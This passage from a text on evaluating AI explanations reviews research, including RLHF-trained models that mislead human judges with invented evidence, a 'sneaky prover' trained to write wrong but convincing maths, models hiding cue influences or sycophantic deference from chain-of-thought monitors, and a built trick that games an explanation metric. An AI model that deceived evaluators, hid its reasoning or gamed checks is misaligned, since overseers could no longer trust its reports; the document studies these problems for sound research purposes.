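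*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In another, a model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their human judges, who mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own.

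After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer-science students had ten minutes for each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
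| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The trained models invented more believable evidence for wrong answers and defended them with more consistent arguments, and their wrong programs often passed every test the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

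Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The reward models for the question task never saw the story, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. The language model saw such a short extract that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-preferences version with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

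They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with people, so the original increases in accepted errors may be inflated but are not refuted. The flawed set-up does resemble a common situation, in which someone reading a model's account of its own behaviour can't see the computation it describes, much as the reward model couldn't see the story. Approval is least reliable as a reward when the reader has nothing to check the text against.

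### Rewarding answers that people can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, rewarded solutions to school maths problems that a reader could check. They worked at OpenAI and called the property legibility, meaning that a reader can follow a solution well enough to spot any error. Their training uses three roles:

| Role | What earns a reward |
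|---|---|
| Verifier | Scoring correct solutions above incorrect ones |
| Helpful prover | Writing correct solutions that the verifier scores highly |
| Sneaky prover | Writing incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly |

The two provers are the same large model with different instructions. The verifier is much smaller, typically pretrained with about a thousandth as much computation, and stands in for a person with limited ability to check the work. In each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from the original model and from earlier rounds' provers, then train the provers against it. Each new verifier therefore learns from errors that earlier ones missed.

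Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem. If $V'$ is positive, the helpful prover receives $V'$ for a correct solution and $-V'$ for an incorrect one, and the signs are reversed for the sneaky prover. Either prover receives −1 for a solution that scores at or below the average. The helpful prover therefore receives −1 for such a solution even if it is correct, but only −0.5 for an incorrect solution with $V' = 0.5$.

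This departs from the theory behind the method, which calls for a reward that always puts correctness first. Kirchner and colleagues tried such a reward, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise which prover had written a solution without checking the maths. With that reward, a very small classifier could tell the provers apart throughout training, whereas with the main reward it could do little better than guess by the last round.

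In a test of legibility with people, 75 contractors had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and they made 15,983 judgements. When a model was trained only to get the right final answer, its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. With prover-verifier training, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

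The prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They may have overestimated the loss, because the prover had to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text. Instead, one model could work out the answer without having to explain it, and another could then turn that work into a clear solution.

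The sneaky prover's errors also became subtler. In a pilot study, ten judges became worse over the rounds at recognising its solutions as wrong. The researchers think the pilot may be flawed, because the judges saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or grown tired.

The verifier's size also matters. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover produced accurate solutions that were hard to read. The method also needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tested it only on fairly easy maths. The human test left out about a third of the problems in each round because their sampled solutions were either all correct or all incorrect.

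A solution can be easy to check without describing how the model found it, and Kirchner and colleagues treat these as separate properties. For a maths problem, an easily checked solution may be enough, but a house seller can't check a predicted price this way. She needs to know how the prediction would change if she replaced the roof or changed the listing.

### Predicting the model's other answers

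In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) turned this need into a score called counterfactual simulatability. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then infers what the model would answer to related questions. An explanation scores well if the model gives the answers the person inferred.

If $C^*$ is the set of related questions for which the explanation implies an answer, then

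$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x') = o(x')\big]$$

Here $h(x')$ is the answer the reader infers for question $x'$, $o(x')$ is the model's actual answer, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A second score, generality, is one minus the average similarity between the questions in $C^*$. An explanation that lets the reader infer answers only to near-copies of the original question therefore has low generality, even if it is precise.

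Suppose a seller asks a model whether her house will sell above its asking price, and the model says yes. Her house is near a station and has a garden. Compare two possible explanations:

- Station: "Homes within ten minutes' walk of a station sell above their asking price, because commuters compete for them."
- Garden: "I answer yes if the listing mentions a garden, and no if it doesn't."

The table gives invented answers to five related questions.

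| Would this sell above its asking price? | Implied by "station" | Implied by "garden" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same house with an old roof | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same house, with the garden left out of the listing | Yes | No | No |
| A flat beside the station, without a garden | Yes | No | No |
| A terraced house near the station with a paved yard | Yes | No | No |
| A farmhouse with a garden, ten miles from a station | Can't tell | Yes | Yes |

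The station explanation implies answers to four questions, and one is correct, so its precision is 25%. The garden explanation implies answers to five, and all are correct. An estate agent would probably prefer the station explanation because it gives a sensible reason. But a seller who believed it might leave her garden out of the listing, and the model would then change its answer to no.

A real explanation in the study failed in a similar way. GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. But it answered no when asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there.

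Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Language models wrote follow-up questions related to each original, and people judged which answers the explanations implied. Precision, the share of these implied answers that matched the model's actual answers, was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. To check the measure, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

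They also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and coherent they seemed. Plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.012, or 0.021 using ranks). Disagreement between raters doesn't account for this, since two people's ratings of the same explanations had a correlation of about 0.39. But noise from the small number of questions could hide a modest relationship. Each explanation determined the answers to only about five or six questions, so an explanation with a true precision of 80% would typically score about 16 points too high or too low. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that rewarding plausible explanations will make them more precise.

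Precision also counts correct predictions that readers could have made without an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures what the explanation adds by having people and language-model judges predict a model's behaviour before and after they see its explanation, then comparing the two sets of predictions.

### Training models on simulatability

Chen and colleagues suggested using the score as a reward and replacing the human reader with a language model. On their yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. *Self-CTRL* (2026) builds a training objective from the same idea, but its main example also shows that a simulatability reward does nothing to change a bad policy. A model might explain that it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". If this is true, the explanation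 predicts refusals perfectly, and an auditor can learn from it that the model will refuse harmless questions and answer some dangerous ones.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied the idea to chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Models often leave out what influenced them. For instance, a prompt might say that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the model chooses B but writes reasoning that never mentions the professor. Each round of training works as follows:

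1. The model answers a question with such a cue in the prompt, and the same question without it.
2. A second language model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue and the model's reasoning and answer. It predicts the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
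4. The model trains on the reasoning that led to correct predictions, and away from the reasoning that didn't.

Leaving out a small constant that keeps the logarithm stable, the loss for a pair of examples is

$$-R\,\log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) \; - \; 0.4\,R\,\log\big(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the question, $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the faithful and unfaithful reasoning, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the answers that follow them. The weight $R$ depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with a simulator that saw only the answer.

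Hase and Potts measured a monitor's success by the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers it catches and the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly clears. Simple accuracy would be a poor measure. On general exam questions, the cues they held back for testing changed only 16% of the answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, so a monitor that always reported "no influence" would be right 84% of the time but score zero on the geometric mean.

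Training gpt-oss-120b raised this score by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor caught 87% of influenced answers after training, up from 12%, with false alarms on fewer than 3% of the others. Asking the models to be faithful or changing their reasoning effort worked much less well. The best prompts scored 25 points below training for a large Qwen model, and the best reasoning-effort setting scored 35 points below training for gpt-oss-120b.

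In one test question, the model had to judge whether it was wrong for a woman to eat a doughnut that her husband had been saving. The prompt included the user's view that it was not wrong. Before training, the model wrote that eating the doughnut was minor and answered no. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge this unacceptable but that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and again answered no. The training made the model disclose that it was deferring to the user but didn't change its answer.

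Rewriting the reasoning worked better than reinforcement learning alone, which samples several versions and rewards the good ones. Rewriting reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. Rewriting also did better on new cues (81% against about 67%) and kept the reasoning at about the same length, while reinforcement learning lengthened it from 137 words to 187.

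The gains were much smaller on ordinary related questions, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. Hase and Potts chose questions that the simulator and the model answered differently, so the simulator couldn't predict the model's answers just by giving its own. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, accuracy rose just as much for a simulator that saw only the model's original answer, so the model's answers had become easier to predict even without the reasoning.

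Training on cues didn't carry over to these ordinary questions either. It also barely improved the score on cues that argue against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. The Qwen model's score rose from 34% to 72% for persuading cues, but only from 53% to 57% for dissuading ones. The model may have learned to report a familiar kind of influence rather than to describe its reasoning in general. All the readers in these experiments were language models, so the results don't show how much the new reasoning would help a person.

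*Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives a reason to test explanations on several readers. It evaluated models trained to explain their own mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts. Five other models served as readers, ranging from the small open model Gemma-3-12B to Anthropic's far stronger Opus 4.8, and tried to predict how changes to the prompt would affect the behaviour. The untrained models' explanations didn't help any reader. The trained models' explanations helped the weak readers but made the strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

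A developer who used only a weak simulator would conclude that the training had worked. Perhaps the weak simulators predicted the model's behavior so poorly that even unreliable claims helped them, while the strong ones could already predict it fairly well and became less accurate by relying on the claims. A person who knows a model well could be misled in the same way.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

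Hase and Potts changed the model's reasoning directly. Some developers avoid this and hide the reasoning from the graders that assign rewards during training. Suppose a grader penalizes flattery by lowering the reward whenever the reasoning says that the model will adjust its answer to suit the user. The model could recover the reward by deferring less to the user, or it could keep deferring and stop saying so. A grader that judges only the reasoning would reward both equally. Anyone checking the reasoning for flattery would then find less of it, even if the model's answers hadn't changed.

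Kirchner and colleagues similarly warn that any pressure on the chain of thought may limit the model's performance and make it more likely to hide its intentions. Hase and Potts's reward gives some protection, because the simulator would predict wrongly if the model left out the professor's influence. However, this protection covers only the kinds of influence tested during training.

Hiding the reasoning from graders avoids one cause of misleading reasoning, but it doesn't make the reasoning faithful or readable. The maths model in the prover-verifier study was rewarded only for its final answers, and its working still became unintelligible. A developer can leave the reasoning alone and train a separate explanation for the user, as Kirchner and colleagues suggest for maths solutions. Writing the explanation after the answer doesn't necessarily make it less informative. In the study by Chen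 and colleagues, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 83.9% when written after the answer and 81.1% when written before it.

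## Testing explanations again where they are used

Once a designer has trained an explanation to score well on a metric, that score can no longer show whether the explanation is good, because training may have raised the score in ways that don't help the user. This is true whether the metric is a count of features, a faithfulness formula or a simulator's accuracy.

The problem arises even if the designer only picks the best of many finished candidates. Suppose each of 100 explanations has a score equal to its real usefulness plus an independent error, and usefulness and error are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, error accounts for half of the gap between the top score and the average score. Scoring the top explanation again with the same formula reproduces the error, but a test with different errors can expose it.

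### A higher score for the same explanation

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows how large the gap can be. It studies comprehensiveness, which is how much a model's confidence drops when the words an explanation highlights are removed. A model that is 70% confident in its answer can therefore score at most 0.7, reaching that only if its confidence falls to zero without those words.

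The researchers added a detector that distinguishes complete texts from those with their highlighted words removed. The system gives the original model's answer for a complete text, but reports zero confidence in that answer when words are missing. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for complete reviews stayed the same. Randomly chosen highlights scored 0.65 with the detector, while the best ordinary method scored 0.38 without it.

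Hsia and colleagues built this trick deliberately, so their result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it. But a training term for comprehensiveness rewards any step toward it, because texts with missing words are easy to tell from complete ones.

A metric that starts as a good guide can also get worse. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) points out that researchers validate a score on the systems that exist at the time. If developers build new systems to score well on it, the old validation may not apply to them. For example, *EVO-LRP* (2025) tunes an attribution method with an evolutionary search that optimises faithfulness, sparseness and sensitivity, three standard metrics for comparing explanations. After such a search, those scores mainly show how well the search worked.

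### The order of checks

A designer can arrange the remaining tests by cost:

1. Score the explanation on a metric that played no part in training, and compare it with a random explanation.
2. Give people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output.
3. Have real users make the real decision.

Both tests with people need a group that sees the model's prediction without an explanation. In a 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen with and without a model that explained its predictions. The results favoured the system, but nobody saw the predictions without the explanations. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) object in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* that the study therefore can't show whether the explanations contributed anything.

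In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend checking that an explanation matches the model before testing it with users. Otherwise, people may spend hours learning from an incorrect explanation.

The metric used for retesting must have different weaknesses from the one used in training. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes searching for explanations that score best on two metrics, then testing them on four others. The explanations stayed competitive on most of the four, which is reassuring. But all six metrics rely on the principle that changing important features should change the prediction, so a weakness in that principle could affect them all. A random explanation came first on one of the four, which is a reason to distrust that metric.

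Metrics based on different principles can give conflicting results. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), training improved the overlap between a model's heatmaps and the image regions annotators had marked. Three other metrics gave conflicting results on whether the trained model or the comparison model was better. The paper recommends reporting such conflicts and claiming an improvement only in the property that improved.

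Sparsity is a particularly poor final test, because moving the seller's three nonzero scores to three randomly chosen features probably makes the explanation wrong but leaves its L0 and L1 values unchanged. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests metrics with similar damage, adding noise to explanations or shuffling their scores and then checking whether each metric gives the intact version a better score. A designer can run the same check on any metric before relying on it. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes that researchers also write down how a method could raise its score without improving the property being measured.

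### When the simplified task gives a different answer

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran a simplified task and a decision task with the same material. People saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. Its explanation was either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

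In the simplified task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 other people made their own judgments about the meals. Of these, 18 had no help from the AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with both kinds of explanation in turn.

| Result | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred after predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
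| Preferred after judging the meals | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the tasks. The researchers think this happened because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI, but can skip it when judging a meal. In the decision task, people preferred the ingredient list but accepted more wrong recommendations with it.

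In the simplified task, people happened to prefer the similar meals, with which people later caught more errors. A designer who asked for preferences only in the more realistic task would have chosen the explanation with which people caught fewer errors. Ratings therefore can't replace measuring performance, even when the task is realistic.

Explanations appeared to raise accuracy from 68% with recommendations alone to 74%. The p-value of 0.02 is too low because the analysis treated about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent. Even a correlation of 0.05 between one person's answers would raise it to roughly 0.12. The AI was designed to be right 75% of the time, so people with explanations did no better than they would have by accepting every recommendation.

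The way researchers observe people can also change the result. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 other people to judge the meals while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Talking through each decision probably made them study the explanations more closely.

### Faithfulness scores and usefulness

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether faithfulness metrics predict which explanations help people. They recruited 1,150 people online and compared six methods that produce heatmaps for image classifiers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without heatmaps. Leaving out the heatmaps kept them from giving away the answers.

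One group saw no heatmaps. To check whether any heatmap would make people pay more attention, the researchers showed another group heatmaps that marked visually striking areas and had nothing to do with the model. They calculated a usefulness score by dividing each group's accuracy by that of the group without heatmaps, so a score above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

| What the model had to distinguish | Useless heatmaps | Range for the six methods |
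|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, using the background | 0.95 | 1.06 to 1.34 |
| Two families of leaves | 1.02 | 1.05 to 1.13 |
| Two species of fox, with many errors | 0.94 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

For the huskies and wolves, people who had studied heatmaps from Grad-CAM, the best method, predicted 84% of the model's answers in the last session, compared with 63% for people without heatmaps. No method helped with the foxes. The best method also depended on the task. Saliency, which marks the pixels where a small change would most affect the output, was among the least useful methods for the huskies and wolves but among the most useful for the leaves.

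Faithfulness didn't predict these differences. Colin and colleagues measured it by how quickly the model's score fell as they removed the most important pixels. Some of the least useful methods scored among the best, so designers still need to test explanations with people even when the metric improves. The study can't establish that greater faithfulness makes explanations less useful, because it covered only six methods per task and one type of faithfulness metric.

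The researchers also measured complexity by how well the heatmaps compressed as image files. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for the huskies and wolves, but the results for the leaves were inconclusive, and complexity didn't explain why heatmaps failed on the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect they failed there because a heatmap shows which parts of an image the model used, but not what it detected in them. If the two kinds of fox differ in the shape of their ears, knowing that the ears matter is little help. This idea rests on one failed task, but if it is right, changing the weight on sparsity or faithfulness would not fix the problem.

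### Fraud analysts making their usual decisions

Amarasinghe and colleagues tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts, the whole team available for this work at their partner company. The analysts reviewed real credit-card transactions for an online retailer and could approve each one, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 transactions, about 15% of them fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work.

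Three conditions used real explanation methods (TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME), each listing six features that raised or lowered the model's fraud score. Two other conditions used false explanations, which listed either random features or irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
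| Transaction data | 9.5% | 79 | 49% |
| Data and fraud score | 8.9% | 51 | 49% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 38% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 41% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 39% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 39% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 30% |

The revenue measure compares the analysts' decisions with perfect ones. It counts a missed fraud as three times the transaction's value and a blocked honest purchase as 0.8 times its value, because some honest customers then pay another way. The time measure includes a ten-minute penalty for each transaction passed to a senior colleague. Analysts who saw the fraud score passed on fewer transactions, and the resulting drop in penalties accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved.

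Real explanations didn't significantly improve any measure of decision quality compared with the score alone, and taken together, they made the analysts slower. The analysts still felt more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. They rated the false explanations lower than the real ones, so they could tell the difference, but their decisions were no worse with the false ones.

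The study is too small to rule out modest effects. With 500 decisions per condition, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of about seven points. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the apparent fall in the share caught, from 49% to about 39%, could be due to chance or could reflect serious harm. The analysts worked with the score alone before they worked with explanations, so practice should have made them faster with explanations. This makes the slowdown more convincing.

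An earlier study by Jesus and colleagues used the same analysts and three explanation methods but found that explanations improved accuracy. In that study, half of the transactions were fraudulent, analysts couldn't pass them on, and every error counted equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all three conditions at once, so nobody knows which mattered most. A designer who tests explanations with the real mix of cases and the real costs of errors doesn't have to guess which of these conditions matters.

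### Rules that made people play worse

An explanation can also leave people less able to do a task on their own. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, taught people a game with the same structure as noughts and crosses but a different appearance, so that experience with noughts and crosses would help less. A program had learned rules for winning. One group studied example moves with explanations based on these rules, while another saw only which moves were right. Each group had 29 people, who took a test before and after training.

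For positions that a player could win in two moves, the rule was short: make a move that gives you two threats and leaves your opponent with none. People who had read the explanation did better on these positions than those who hadn't (p = 0.028). The rule for winning in three moves was a chain of conditions that included the whole two-move rule. On these positions, people who had read the explanation did worse after training than before it (p = 0.005). For wins in one move, the explanations made no difference.

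The harm remains statistically significant after correcting for tests on three kinds of position, but the benefit doesn't. Both results come from a group selected for middling scores on the first test, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to the rule's length, which exceeded what participants could describe in their own words. They estimated that limit from the same experiment, so it still needs testing on new people. But the possibility of harm is another reason to include a group without explanations, because if everyone had read the rules, the researchers might have blamed the lower scores on tiredness.

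### A test plan for the house-price explanation

Suppose the designer has trained a model to explain each predicted house price with three scores and wants to know whether the scores help sellers. The designer could collect past sales and ask people who are about to sell a home whether they would have listed each house at the predicted price. Listing counts as correct if the house sold for close to that price. The designer would randomly assign participants to see either the prediction alone or the prediction with the three scores.

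Assume that 70% of decisions are correct without the explanation, and that a rise to 75% would justify showing it. The designer wants an 80% chance of detecting such a rise, and a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. With $p_1 = 0.70$ and $p_2 = 0.75$, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

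In the normal distribution, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. Halving the rise to 2.5 points would roughly quadruple the number of decisions needed.

If each person judges 25 houses, the decisions aren't independent, because a cautious seller is cautious about all of them. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two decisions by the same person and $m$ the number of decisions each person makes. The designer then has to multiply $n$ by

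$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With $\rho = 0.05$, the factor is 2.2, so each group needs 2,750 decisions from 110 people. If we had treated the decisions as independent, we would have calculated only 50 people. Asking each person about more houses reduces the number of people needed, but never below about 63 per group.

The designer should fix the main measure before starting and record the others alongside it:

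| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of correct decisions, weighted by cost if some errors are worse |
| Time | Time to reach a decision, plus any work it creates for others |
| Reliance on wrong advice | Share of wrong predictions that people follow |
| Errors caught | Share of wrong predictions that people reject and replace with a better answer |

For a yes-or-no decision, the last two add up to 100%. They may not when people set their own price, because a seller can notice that a prediction is too high and then set a price that is too low. The designer also needs to record how often people reject correct predictions, since someone who rejects every prediction will never follow a wrong one.

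Wrong predictions are harder to study because they are less common. If the model misprices one house in five, 2,750 decisions include 550 wrong predictions. That is enough to detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of errors people catch, which requires about 460 wrong predictions after allowing for each person seeing five of them. If the model misprices only one house in 20, the same number of decisions includes about 140 wrong predictions, which is far too few. Adding mispriced houses would solve this but might make people more suspicious than usual. It is safer to recruit more people, or to run a separate test for errors and report its unusual mix of houses.

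Judging past sales differs from pricing one's own home, where the seller's money is at stake. A final test would use real listings, and because each seller makes only one decision, it would need about 1,250 sellers in each group. If that is impossible, the designer can use a smaller trial to look for large harms, but a lack of significant differences wouldn't prove that the explanation is safe.

### When to test again

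When an explanation passes a test, the result applies to the conditions of that test. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) recommends designing an explanation around who needs it, what they need explained and how it reaches them. A change to any of these, or to the model or training objective, is a reason to test again.

| Change | Why the old result may not hold |
|---|---|
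| Model | A different error rate can change which explanation is best |
| User group | An estate agent may already know what a seller has to learn |
| Task | The usefulness of saliency heatmaps differed between wolves and leaves |
| Interface | Thinking aloud changed which explanation people preferred |
| Penalty weight | The most important feature in the list may change |

The meal experiment shows why the error rate matters. People caught more errors with similar meals but did slightly better with the ingredient list when the AI was right. If both differences are real, the similar meals lead to more correct decisions only when the AI is wrong more than once in six recommendations. An improvement to the model could therefore make the other explanation the better choice. (The three-point difference when the AI was right wasn't statistically significant, so the exact threshold is uncertain.)

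The stage at which an explanation fails helps locate the fault. Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026) argue in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* that goals such as trust depend on more basic properties such as faithfulness, so a designer should check the basic ones first.

If an explanation scores high on the trained metric but low on the untrained one, that suggests a problem with the formula. For instance, the L1 penalty may have shrunk the scores it kept, and refitting them could restore their faithfulness. If the formulas agree but people can't predict the model, the weight may be wrong. The designer can try a longer and a shorter list and see whether people predict better with either. If no weight helps, as one would expect for the fox heatmaps, the explanation lacks a property that people need.

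When an explanation works in the simplified task but not in the real decision, the designer usually has to reconsider the choice of property or the interface. The fraud analysts said in interviews that they wanted to check explanations against other data and to know how accurate earlier explanations had been. They could do neither with a list of six features, however faithful it was. They also suggested putting the important information in one window to avoid scrolling, which no change to the training objective would achieve. Sometimes it is better to leave the explanation out. The analysts may already have recognised the warning signs the model used, in which case they learned nothing new from a list of them.

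### Whether testing with people costs too much

Researchers rarely test explanations with people. In the 2025 review by Suh and colleagues, only 0.7% of papers reported a human study. At the seminar that Stumpf and colleagues describe, one speaker had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations across 160 publications, and another noted that few researchers repeat earlier studies. The field has many formulas but little evidence about which ones predict that an explanation will help.

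Studies with people are often slow and expensive when they involve real decisions. Fraud analysts are scarce, so a designer can't ask them to assess every penalty weight. But studies sometimes take less time than expected. At about a minute each, 1,250 decisions take about 21 hours of work.

Simplified tests cost even less. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one explanation method on one task at about 50 dollars, so a designer could screen ten penalty weights for about 500 dollars, then test two or three of them with the real users. Groups of 30, as in that study, are large enough to identify explanations that nobody can use but too small to distinguish between explanations that are almost equally useful.

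The screening should use people's performance instead of their ratings and drop only clear failures. In the meal experiment, people were equally accurate in the prediction task with either explanation, so a designer following this rule would have kept both. The designer would then have seen in the decision task that people caught more errors with one explanation than with the other.
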